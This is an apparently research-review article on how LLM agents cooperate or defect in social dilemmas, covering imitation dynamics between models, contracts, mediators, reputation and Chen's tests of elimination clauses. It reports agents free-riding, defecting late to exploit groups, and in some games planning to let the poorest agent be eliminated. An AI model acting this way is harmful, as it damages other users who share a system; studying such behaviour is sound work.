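| **Groups reaching the target, pool of 30** | 0% | 100% | 100% |

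Qwen usually skips the last payment, while Gemini pays exactly its fair share. In the pool of six, copying favoured Qwen at every level of risk. At 50% and 90% risk, this was worse than picking one of the five models at random, which would have succeeded about 75% of the time. In the pool of 30, copying favoured Gemini at 50% and 90% risk, and Qwen at 10%. Neither model is a good choice at 10%, because paying nothing would earn more.

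One case at a risk of 50% shows why the size of the pool matters. When one Qwen agent played with five Gemini agents, it earned 14.40 units on average, while each Gemini agent earned 13.96. In a group of six Gemini agents, each earned 20. Qwen's late defection therefore left it with 5.6 units less than a sixth Gemini agent would have earned, but it reduced the other agents' earnings by 6.04 units each.

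In a pool of six with one Qwen user, Qwen earns 0.44 units more than Gemini, so a Gemini user who compares results with the Qwen user copies it with a probability of 61%. In a pool of 30 with one Qwen user, most Gemini users are in groups without Qwen and earn 20 units. This raises Gemini's average to 18.96, which is 4.56 more than Qwen earns, so a Gemini user would copy Qwen with a probability of only about 1%. The advantage switched from Qwen to Gemini once the pool had eight users at a risk of 50%, or seven users at a risk of 90%.

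Gemini does best in the long run at 50% risk, but it is very unlikely to take over a pool of Qwen users directly. In a pool of 30 Qwen users, a single Gemini user has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of converting everyone. A single Claude user has a 52% chance, and a single Gemini user then has an 87% chance of converting the pool of Claude users. Claude makes this two-step route possible because its small overpayments let its groups tolerate some Qwen agents. Without Claude, Gemini still dominates in the long run, but a pool that starts with Qwen could stay with it for much longer.

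These results also depend on which models are available and how strongly users react to payoffs. Without Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna takes over the pool of 30 at moderate and high risk. When β is 0.1, no model dominates the pool of six. All the payoffs came from the standard prompt. Qwen's last-round behaviour varied widely with the prompt's wording, so another prompt might favour another model.

Willis and colleagues kept the number of users at 512 and varied how many played together. They found that cooperation did worse in larger groups. In a larger group, each agent's contribution has less effect, and the group is less likely to contain only cooperators. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six agents and varied the size of the pool of users who could compare results. They found that cooperation did better in a larger pool at moderate and high risk, which is compatible with the first finding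 because the two studies varied different things. A larger pool includes groups that are doing better, so a user is less likely to copy an agent that got ahead by damaging its own group.

### Copying whole groups

Users in these simulations copy individual agents. A company that runs many teams of agents might instead copy its most successful team. In the case above, the group with one Qwen agent earned 84 units in total, and the group of six Gemini agents earned 120. Copying the more successful group would spread Gemini, even though the Qwen agent earned more than the others in its group.

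*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on the agents' prompts. According to Huynh and colleagues, prompts that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while selection between groups kept them prosocial. Group selection was less deliberate in Willis and colleagues' simulation, where cooperative groups formed by chance and users still copied individuals.

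Cooperation can survive individual selection, especially in two-player games. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas on networks, with strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi. The prompts evolved through copying and mutation for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network, although its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

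When models write new prompts or strategies for each generation, selection may not be the only cause of change. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of the agents survived each generation and advised newly created agents on strategy. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. These differences may arise because each model tends to rewrite strategies in a certain direction, regardless of which agents survive. The market study therefore included a version without selection to separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting.

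### When model providers are the players

Many users may get advice from the same model, and its provider could choose that advice with all of them in mind. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues analyse this mathematically in *Who Is Really Playing* (2026). In their model, each provider tells its clients how to play, aiming to maximise their total payoff. Clients follow the instructions and meet at random, without knowing who advises the other player.

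In one example, clients play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other −5. One provider advises 90% of clients and the other advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate, since they mostly meet one another, and the small provider tells its clients to defect, since they mostly meet cooperators. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small provider's average −0.4.

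The model fixes the providers' shares. If clients could switch, those who copied the most successful would move to the small provider. With these payoffs, the same instructions would remain an equilibrium until the small provider had 40% of the clients. Its clients would then average −1.6, still better than the −3.2 of the large provider's clients. Cooperation that depends on one provider's large market share could therefore cause that provider to lose clients.

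A large share is an advantage in some other games. In one, three clients each choose 0 or 1, and those in the majority split a prize of 100. The larger provider's clients do better in every equilibrium of this game, so users who copy the most successful would tend to increase its lead.

Shared advice changes the equilibria of a single round only if some provider advises clients in more than one role of the same interaction. If one provider advised only buyers and another only sellers, the equilibria would be the same as if the clients had chosen for themselves. Shaki and colleagues also prove that when the game repeats and providers care enough about the future, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. Each such outcome is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no provider could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. These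 outcomes include cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theorem doesn't establish which one providers would reach.

Providers may not currently optimise for all their clients together. Shaki and colleagues note that developers typically optimise today's models to give useful answers to individual users, so the analysis is more a warning about what could happen if that changed.

### What imitation models leave out

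Willis and colleagues point out that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. It also assumes that users can see one another's payoffs. Someone whose assistant gets a slow response from an online service may not know how other people's assistants did, or whether one of them caused the delay.

The Fermi rule makes users unusually willing to switch. When two users have earned the same amount, one copies the other half the time, although a real user would probably keep a familiar product. Subtracting a switching cost from the payoff difference is a simple way to model this reluctance. In the pool of six at 50% risk, a cost of 1 unit would lower the probability that a Gemini user copies the Qwen user from 61% to 36%, and the probability of the opposite switch from 39% to 19%. An equal cost for everyone would therefore slow Qwen's spread without reversing it, but strong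 loyalty to Gemini could stop it.

Developers can respond too, by changing a model that exploits others or by releasing a new one before the population settles. Designers of the shared system can also change the rules, for example by giving agents access to contracts or mediators. Tewolde and colleagues found that selection can then increase cooperation.

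## How can a rule make cooperation an equilibrium?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so self-interested agents will cooperate only if somebody changes the game. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this: repeating the game, letting agents see one another's records, offering them a mediator, and letting them sign contracts. None of these rules forbids defection or adds points from outside the game.

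Defecting remains the dominant action under many other changes, such as letting the players talk beforehand, having one of them commit to a move first, or having an outsider recommend moves to both. The four rules can work because they change what a defector ends up with. In the calculations below, each player again gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

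### Repeating the game

Suppose the same two players meet again with probability δ after every round. Each cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If both keep cooperating, each can expect a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

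2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which makes cooperation worth 10 points and defection 7. The threat to defect forever is credible, because a player who expects the other to do so does best to defect too. The strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### Letting agents see records

If agents change partners every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again. Other agents can punish the defector instead if they can see what it did. A first-order record lists an agent's own past actions. A higher-order record also shows whom the agent played against and how those partners had behaved before.

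The extra information matters because punishment looks like defection. Suppose agents cooperate only with partners who have never defected, and an agent with a clean record meets a known defector who will defect again. With δ at 0.8, punishing the defector gives the agent 1 point now and 1 in every later round, because its own record is no longer clean, for a total of 5 points. Cooperating gives it nothing now but 2 in every later round, for a total of 8. The agent therefore does better by cooperating, and if everyone reasons this way, the threat of punishment is not credible. Agents that don't punish because it would lower their own payoff are known as second-order free riders.

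A higher-order record lets agents tell a justified defection from an unjustified one. Under one such norm, called Standing, everyone starts out "good" and becomes "bad" only by defecting against a good partner. Two good agents cooperate, and any other pair defects. An agent loses nothing by punishing a bad partner, but if it defects against a good one, it gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation is again an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2.

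### Delegating to a mediator

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable entity that plays for agents who ask it to, following rules fixed in advance. It cannot force anyone to take part. For example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
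| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A earns as much by delegating as by defecting if B cooperates or defects, and 1 point more by delegating if B delegates. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. Both players delegating is an equilibrium in which each earns 2 points.

To make cooperation an equilibrium, the mediator must not cooperate on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If it did, delegating would be just another way to cooperate, and the other player could exploit the delegator by defecting.

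A simple mediator, which agents only choose whether to join, can work in many games. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that every symmetric game has a mediator of this kind for which everyone joining is an equilibrium and gives the highest total payoff.

### Signing a contract

Now suppose a contract requires a player who defects against a cooperator to transfer 2 points to that cooperator. Once both players sign, the payoffs are as follows.

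| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Players can still defect, but each now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action, as it would be with any payment above 1.

The contract takes effect only if both sign. If both expect it to work, signing leads to 2 points each and refusing leads to 1. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie that players will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each can commit to payments without the other's consent.

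Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, tested similar contracts on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards instead of reading a prompt. With contracts, groups of two, four and eight agents reached the highest possible total score in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that could only make voluntary gifts did not reach it, because the option to give points away cannot change a game's Nash equilibria.

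### One theorem for all four rules

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general result about games in which all players move once, at the same time. If *s*\* is a Nash equilibrium of such a game, and *a* is a combination of actions that gives every player a higher payoff than *s*\* does, then the payoffs of *a* are possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under mediation and under contracts. The same holds for repetition and reputation with higher-order records, if δ is high enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, *s*\* is mutual defection and *a* is mutual cooperation.

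The proof uses the same idea for every rule. Players follow *a* as long as everyone else does, and switch to *s*\* if anyone deviates. Because *s*\* is itself an equilibrium, no player gains by failing to carry out this threat.

- **Repetition.** Let *M* be larger than anything a player could gain from one deviation, and let *d* be the amount by which the player prefers *a* to *s*\*. Deviating gains less than *M* once and loses *d* in every later round. It cannot pay if *M* ≤ *d*δ/(1 − δ), which is true when δ is close enough to 1.
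- **Reputation.** The Standing norm takes the place of grim trigger, and the calculation is the same.
- **Mediation.** The mediator plays *a* if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays *s*\* for those who did. A player who stays out therefore gets no more than in *s*\*.
- **Contracts.** Each player who follows *a* collects *M* from every other player. These payments cancel out if everyone follows *a*, but a player who deviates gives up more than it could gain.

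The agents in the experiments also propose and vote on mediators and contracts, so the proof has to cover those steps. In the equilibrium, every agent proposes the same suitable design, votes only for it, and plays *s*\* if any other design wins. An agent therefore gains nothing by proposing a different design.

The theorem covers only outcomes that are better for everyone than *s*\*. Contracts can also support outcomes that would otherwise leave some players worse off, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. In a traffic game that Christoffersen and colleagues use, an ambulance behind a line of cars loses 100 points for every moment of delay, while each car loses 1. The cars have no reason to make way, but the ambulance can give them some of its points for doing so and still come out ahead.

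### Allowing a good equilibrium or excluding bad ones

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists under each rule, but it doesn't rule out bad ones. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium when the game repeats. If B defects instead of delegating, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. If B refuses to sign a contract, A's signature has no effect, so A gains nothing by signing. Tewolde and colleagues note that it remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium for everyone to defect and to reject the contract if there is one.

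Economists study this problem in implementation theory, which asks whether someone can design rules whose equilibria meet a given goal. *Mechanism Design* (Maskin, 2007) defines a rule as implementing a goal if its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the desired outcomes. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1998) states this as two requirements, that every desired outcome can arise in equilibrium and that no equilibrium has an undesired outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the four rules meet the first requirement but not the second.

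Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, give an example of a rule with both good and bad equilibria. A planner asks at least three people to report a fact they all know, and ignores a single dissenter. Everyone telling the truth is an equilibrium, since nobody can change the result alone. Everyone telling the same lie is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. Maskin and Sjostrom trace the study of rules with only good Nash equilibria to Groves and Ledyard in 1977, Hurwicz and Schmeidler in 1978, and a paper by Maskin that circulated in 1977 and was published in 1999.

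Designers can sometimes remove bad equilibria by having players move in stages. Moore and Repullo (1988) show that this makes many more goals achievable in subgame-perfect equilibrium. Under reasonable conditions, it works even with two players and needs no more than three stages. Peleg and Procaccia examine which goals a mediator can achieve without leaving bad equilibria, using equilibria that also withstand deviations by groups.

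Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma agree to a contract in stages. A proposes the contract above, plus a fee of 0.99 that B pays for signing, and B can only accept or reject the offer. B no longer has to guess whether A will sign. B gets 1.01 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so B accepts, and both cooperate. A can raise the fee toward 1, and in equilibrium B accepts a fee of exactly 1, which leaves A with 3 points and B with 1. Christoffersen and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that when one agent proposes and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff.

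With three or more agents, the proof needs a further assumption. If two agents respond to an offer at the same time and each expects the other to refuse, neither gains by accepting, so refusal can still be an equilibrium. Having them respond one after the other would solve this.

Excluding the bad equilibrium also has a drawback, since the proposer takes the entire gain from cooperation. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting payments to make the result fairer, though this may reduce the total gain. They also show that inefficient equilibria can return if more than one agent may propose.

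Mediators have a similar limit. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) analyses a mediator that acts only if at least two agents delegate to it. In two-player games, delegating is never worse than acting alone. If nobody randomises, the total payoff in any equilibrium where both delegate is at least as high as in the best equilibrium without the mediator. But equilibria without delegation remain, so the only guarantee for every equilibrium is a total payoff no lower than in the worst original one.

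### Six models under each rule

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every agent to maximise its own points and had the models play in every possible combination, three times each. This produced more than 50,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games:

- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and get that amount if the prices match. If they differ, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Undercutting leads both to 2.
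- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep or contribute 1 point. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally.

Under repetition and reputation, agents saw the last three rounds and knew that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Because this history is so short, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that agents would have no reason to carry out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector punished for three rounds would lose an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, more than the 1 point it gained by defecting.

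The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. They would score 0% if everyone defected and 100% if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the average after replicator dynamics, in which models that earn more become more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this average for reputation, where partners change every round.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | Average after selection |
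|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, higher-order** | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% | – |
| **Reputation, first-order** | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% | – |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% | 99.2% |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% | 99.9% |

Without a rule, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The public goods studies described earlier, however, found free-riding mainly in reasoning models. The instruction to maximise one's own points may explain part of the difference.

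The trust game's scores have to be read differently from the others because they measure only how often the first player invested. If the first player invests, the two players get 20 points in total, whether or not the second player shares them. If the first player doesn't invest, they get 8. An investment that returned nothing to the first player therefore raises the score as much as one that returned a fair share.

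Averages can also hide large differences between models. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 available if everyone cooperated. Such results are possible because contracts move points between players. Both figures varied a lot between repetitions, and Claude's average rose to 1.15 after selection.

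The bad equilibria may still have existed even though cooperation rose above 99% after selection. The simulated population started with equal shares of all six models, and a different starting mix could lead to a different outcome. Like the conditional cooperators described earlier, agents that use grim trigger spread only if they are common enough at the start. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ at 0.8, if a share *x* of agents uses grim trigger and the rest always defect, grim-trigger agents expect 4 + 6*x* points per partner and defectors expect 5 + 2*x*. Grim trigger therefore spreads only if *x* starts above one quarter.

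Under mediation, agents that delegate expect 1 + *x* and defectors expect 1, so delegation can spread from any starting share but has almost no advantage while it is rare. Mediation also relies on players avoiding weakly dominated strategies. Work by Cabrales and Ponti, cited by Maskin and Sjostrom, shows that evolutionary dynamics can lead to the wrong equilibrium under rules of this kind.

### Why equally sound rules gave different results

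One likely reason is that the rules require different amounts of confidence in other agents. Once a suitable contract is in force, an agent should cooperate whatever it thinks the others will do. With a well-designed mediator, an agent only has to see that delegating cannot hurt it. When the game is repeated, it has to expect its partner to cooperate and to punish defection. With reputation, it has to expect the same of strangers, who must also interpret its record correctly. The average gains follow this order, from contracts with the largest to reputation with the smallest.

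The agents' behaviour under the reputation rules supports this explanation. GPT-5.2 classified their written reasoning as mentioning uncertainty about other players in 58% of cases. The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a good record brought little reward.

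In theory, punishment is credible only with higher-order records, but these lowered cooperation further, possibly because the agents struggled with the longer, more complicated histories. They also responded to δ in the wrong direction, cooperating less when another round was more likely. With first-order records in the prisoner's dilemma, they achieved 54% of the possible gain when δ was 0.7, 41% when it was 0.8 and 32% when it was 0.9.

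The reputation rules worked much better in a stag hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium. Out of 5 points, agents averaged 3.67 without a rule, 4.89 with higher-order records and 4.96 with first-order ones. Contracts raised the average only to 4.33, and GPT-4o and Qwen did little or no better with contracts than without a rule. Adding payments to a game that doesn't need them can apparently confuse weaker models.

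The way agents chose a contract or mediator also affected the results. Each agent proposed a design and then approved as many proposals as it liked. The design with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant, and in the public goods game 94% did. The trust game was harder for most models, and 50% to 67% of their contracts worked, compared with 83% of Claude's.

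Voting made up for many of the bad proposals, since a group needs only one good design. In most games, at least one proposal won approval from every agent 70% to 90% of the time. All the agents then signed the winning contract even more often. They were less reliable in using mediators, because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the one they had helped choose. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant action but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

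A single such failure does more damage in a larger group. In the three-player public goods game, if one player stays out, the mediator has to defect for the other two. Otherwise, the player who stayed out would get 2 points instead of the 1.5 it would get by delegating. If each agent independently delegated 80% of the time, all three would do so in only 51% of games. This may be why mediation achieved just 47% of the possible gain. Under a contract that all three have signed, one agent's mistake doesn't remove the others' reason to cooperate.

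### What the rules take for granted

Contracts need someone to detect defection and collect the payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a payment of 2 points reaches the cooperator with probability *r*, cooperation remains dominant only if 2*r* is greater than 1, so the system must enforce the contract more than half the time. A payment of 4 points would need to succeed only more than a quarter of the time, but a cooperator who was wrongly charged would lose more points.

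Some losses are also hard to compensate. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item that is worth more to its owner than to anyone else because of an emotional attachment. A user who slows down an online service cannot give back the time that others lost, so a contract would have to compensate them with money or priority in the queue.

A mediator has to do what it announced, and agents have to believe that it will. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the mediator mistakenly cooperates for a lone delegator. Delegating then has a lower expected payoff than defecting unless more than one in nine partners also delegates. Without that risk, delegating is never worse than defecting, so even a small doubt about the mediator can make the best choice depend on what others do. In the richer marketplace simulation in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*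 (2026), agents vote on such designs, and the prompt includes a warning that cancelling a trade when only one side delegates prevents exploitation but may discourage use of the mediator.

The calculations apply only to agents that care only about their own points. An agent that wanted to finish ahead of its partner would behave differently under some of the rules. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting first against grim trigger would give it a 3-point lead, so the threat of retaliation would not stop it. The 2-point contract would still deter it, because a defector ends up behind a cooperator. This motive almost never appeared in the models' written reasoning, but another user's instructions could introduce it.

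A rule that gets the players to cooperate can also harm people outside the game. In the traveler's dilemma, full cooperation means that both sellers charge their customers the highest price.

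## How much can one sentence of a rule change?

A contract that compensates the victim makes the defector bear the loss. Many groups of agents may instead work under a cruder clause that decides who bears the loss when the group falls short, regardless of fault. For example, if several assistants overrun a shared computing budget, the operator could shut all of them down, pause one at random, or cut off the one with the least budget left. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) tested how much such a clause matters by changing it while keeping the agents, the task and the rest of the prompt the same.

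### Three agents, one target and five rules

In Chen's game, three copies of one model hold 12 units between them and have three rounds to pay a target amount into a shared fund. Payments add up across rounds, and the game ends as soon as the fund reaches the target. If the fund is still short after the last round, every remaining agent is eliminated. The prompt told each agent to survive and become the richest.

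The five rules differ in what happens after an earlier round that leaves the fund short. An agent that drops out forfeits its remaining units, so the group can no longer use them. Each rule invites a different kind of failure:

- **All or nothing.** Nobody drops out before the end. Waiting costs nothing at first, so each agent can leave the paying to others.
- **Random.** A random draw removes one agent. Unless a payment completes the target, it does nothing to protect the agent that made it.
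- **Vote.** The agents vote one of themselves out. An agent can try to survive by winning votes instead of paying, and each removal takes away units that the group may need.
- **Poorest loses.** The agent with the fewest units left drops out. Paying moves an agent closer to the bottom, and the others can simply let the poorest go.
- **Richest loses.** The agent with the most units left drops out. The richest can pay just enough to pass that rank to someone else. If the fund is still short, the group loses its largest remaining reserve.

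Economists have studied similar clauses for human teams. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that punishing one random "scapegoat" when output falls short can make full effort an equilibrium, if the penalty is large enough or the workers dislike risk enough. Punishing everyone except one random worker works under a wider range of conditions. In this model a single shirker triggers the punishment, so a worker who expects the others to work has a reason to work too. The rule can also have bad equilibria, because a worker who expects somebody else to shirk may have no reason to work.

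GPT-5.1 seems to have reasoned like the second worker. In its failed games under the random rule, the agents said in 49% of their first-round explanations that paying could not reduce their own risk. First-round payments came to only 37% of the target.

### Why a group can let its poorest agent go

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 hold 1, 5 and 6 units, the target is 10, and the poorest loses. If agents 2 and 3 each contribute 5 in the first round, all three survive, with 1, 0 and 1 units left.

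Now suppose that nobody pays in the first round. Agent 1 drops out. Agents 2 and 3 still have 11 units between them, so they each pay 5 in the second round and survive with 0 and 1 units, as before.

No agent can improve its own result by paying something in the first round, if agents 2 and 3 will go on to pay whatever remains of their 5 units each:

- **Agent 1** can pay at most 1 unit. The fund still falls short and agent 1 is still the poorest, so it drops out anyway.
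- **Agent 2** merely pays part of its 5 units early if it pays less than 4. Agent 1 still drops out, and agent 2 still ends with nothing. If it pays 4, it ties with agent 1 as the poorest and has a 50% chance of dropping out. If it pays all 5, it drops out for certain.
- **Agent 3** also gains nothing by paying less than 5 early. Paying 5 would leave it tied with agent 1, and paying all 6 would make it the poorest.

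The second-round payments are stable too. If agent 2 held back, it could at best outlast agent 3, but would then have to pay the missing units itself and again end with 0. If agent 3 held back, it would outlast agent 2, pay the rest and again end with 1. Like Chen's formal model, this assumes that agents care first about surviving and then about how many units they have left.

Saving everyone is also an equilibrium under the same rule, as long as an agent that underpays in the first round expects to make up the difference itself. Agents 2 and 3 end with the same number of units in both equilibria, so they gain no units by sacrificing agent 1. However, the prompt's goal of becoming the richest could give agent 3 a reason to do so, because it would then be the richest alone instead of tying with agent 1 at 1 unit.

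A first round without payments is more dangerous under most of the other rules. If the richest loses, that round removes agent 3 and leaves 6 units, too few to reach the target, so the whole group is lost. Under the random rule, the survivors can still reach the target only if the draw removes agent 1, a one-in-three chance. If the poorest loses, the other two can skip the first round knowing that they can still save themselves.

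### The same agents under different rules

There are 19 ways to split 12 units among three agents in whole numbers. Chen combined each split with every target from 1 to 12, which gives 228 settings. Seven models played every setting under all five rules, usually four to six times, for a total of 33,924 games. The table shows the share of agents that dropped out. The last column shows how often the group lost its poorest agent under the rule that the poorest loses.

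| | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest loses | Richest loses | Games that cost the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% | 87% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% | 86% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% | 59% |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% | 38% |
| **GPT-4.1 nano** | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% | 30% |
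| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% | 41% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% | 63% |

The gap between a model's best and worst rule ranged from 22 percentage points for GPT-4.1 nano to 58 for Claude Haiku 4.5. "All or nothing" was the safest rule for every model except Gemini 3 Pro, which did best under "richest loses". The worst rule was "poorest loses" for the two Gemini models, the vote for GPT-5.1, and "richest loses" for the other four. Changing the model mattered as much as changing the rule. Under the vote, GPT-4.1 nano lost 8% of its agents and GPT-5.1 lost 76%.

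Part of the difference between rules would appear even if agents ignored them. A group that pays nothing in the first round and everything in the second loses nobody under all or nothing, but loses one agent under each of the other rules. Without the all-or-nothing column, the gap between the best and worst rule shrinks to between 14 and 39 points. That gap is still large, but it reflects how harsh the rules are as well as how agents respond to them.

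"Poorest loses" and "richest loses" are easier to compare, because both remove one agent after each early failure. Gemini 3 Pro's share of agents lost was 39 percentage points higher under "poorest loses", while Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 23 points higher under "richest loses". Recovery is still harder under "richest loses", because losing a rich agent removes more units. In GPT-4.1 mini's failed games, the survivors could still cover the shortfall 96% of the time after losing the poorest agent, but only 33% after losing the richest.

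Chen also reports that "poorest loses" was not clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 settings for any model. This is weak evidence against the rule for five of the models, because they lost almost nobody under "all or nothing", so no other rule could do much better in any setting. The finding is more informative for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which often failed under "all or nothing" too.

The rule removes the poorest after any early round that falls short, even if the agents only miscalculated, so the figures in the last column, from 30% to 87%, don't show that agents set out to sacrifice the poorest. The agents' written explanations give some evidence of intent. In one game, the agents held 0, 2 and 10 units and the target was 12. One agent planned to contribute nothing so that the agent with 0 units would be removed, and then to contribute all 12 units itself in the last round. This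 plan could not have worked, because no agent had more than 10 units.

Other failures occurred without any agent planning against another. At high targets, GPT-4.1 mini's richest agents contributed 52% of their units while the poorest contributed 81%, apparently because the richest were trying to avoid ending up at the bottom. The poorest agent lost its place in the first round 265 times, the middle one 87 times and the richest 7 times. Under the vote, GPT-5.1's agents kept their units as a bargaining tool. Where that rule failed, they contributed only 5% of the target in the first round, then voted out both rich and poor agents.

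An independent experiment with markets supports the finding that the best rule depends on the model. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four buyers and four sellers trade under five sets of rules, with the same private values and costs each time. On average, agents achieved 89% of the possible gains when they submitted sealed offers for a program to match, but 56% when they bargained in random pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 81% in pairs and 35% in an auction where agents took turns to post or accept offers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 33% in pairs and 81% in the auction. An evaluator who tried only one of these two markets would therefore get a ranking of the two models that the other market would reverse.

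### Deleting the words that name the loser

To test how much the wording matters, Chen deleted the sentence that told agents who would drop out. The program still removed the poorest or the richest agent, but the prompts for the two rules became identical. The test used only GPT-5.1, which had lost more agents than any other model under the rule that the poorest loses. It covered 17 settings, with four games per setting under each rule, so each percentage in the table comes from 68 games. The last column gives the share of agents lost when the poorest loses minus the share lost when the richest loses.

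| | Games that cost the poorest agent | Difference between the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| **One round, loser named** | 81% | +18 points |
| **One round, loser not named** | 22% | 0 points |
| **Three rounds, loser named** | 87% | +41 points |
| **Three rounds, loser not named** | 65% | −5 points |
| **Three rounds, loser named in neutral wording** | 84% | +36 points |
| **Three rounds, loser named, cooperative goal** | 68% | +28 points |
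| **Three rounds, loser named, survival as the only goal** | 78% | +57 points |

In the one-round version, deleting the sentence cut the number of games that cost the poorest agent from 55 to 15 out of 68. Payments rose from 29% of the target to 129% on average. (An average above 100% does not mean that every group succeeded, because overpayment in some games can offset shortfalls in others.)

The fall in the second column from 18 points to zero adds little to this evidence. Agents that read identical prompts and play only one round cannot tell the two rules apart, so they should fail about equally often under both.

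Chen concludes that naming the loser, rather than the payoffs, drove the agents to sacrifice it. The deleted sentence also carried information, however, because it told the other agents that they were safe. Consider the example with 1, 5 and 6 units again, but with a single round in which a missed target costs one agent. (The reported figures imply that it did. Deleting the sentence lowered the share of games that cost the poorest agent by 59 points and the share of agents lost by 13, and these falls would have been equal if a missed target had cost all three.)

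With the sentence in the prompt, agent 3 is certain to have 6 units if it pays nothing. It cannot then be the poorest, so it will survive whatever the others do. Paying would only leave it with fewer units. The same reasoning applies to agent 2, and agent 1 cannot reach the target alone. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the group loses agent 1. Unlike the three-round game, this version has no better equilibrium.

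Without the sentence, the rule no longer implies that agent 3 is safe. If agent 3 treats each agent as equally likely to drop out, it faces a one-in-three risk of dropping out when the group misses the target, so it has a reason to help reach the target. A selfish agent that calculated correctly could therefore respond strongly to the deletion even if names had no special influence on it.

The version with neutral wording removed the dramatic language but still said who would lose, and its result hardly differed from the original. This suggests that dramatic language was not the cause, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of a name from that of the information. A better test would be to tell each agent privately whether it was safe, without mentioning rich or poor. If agents still paid little, the information would be the more likely explanation.

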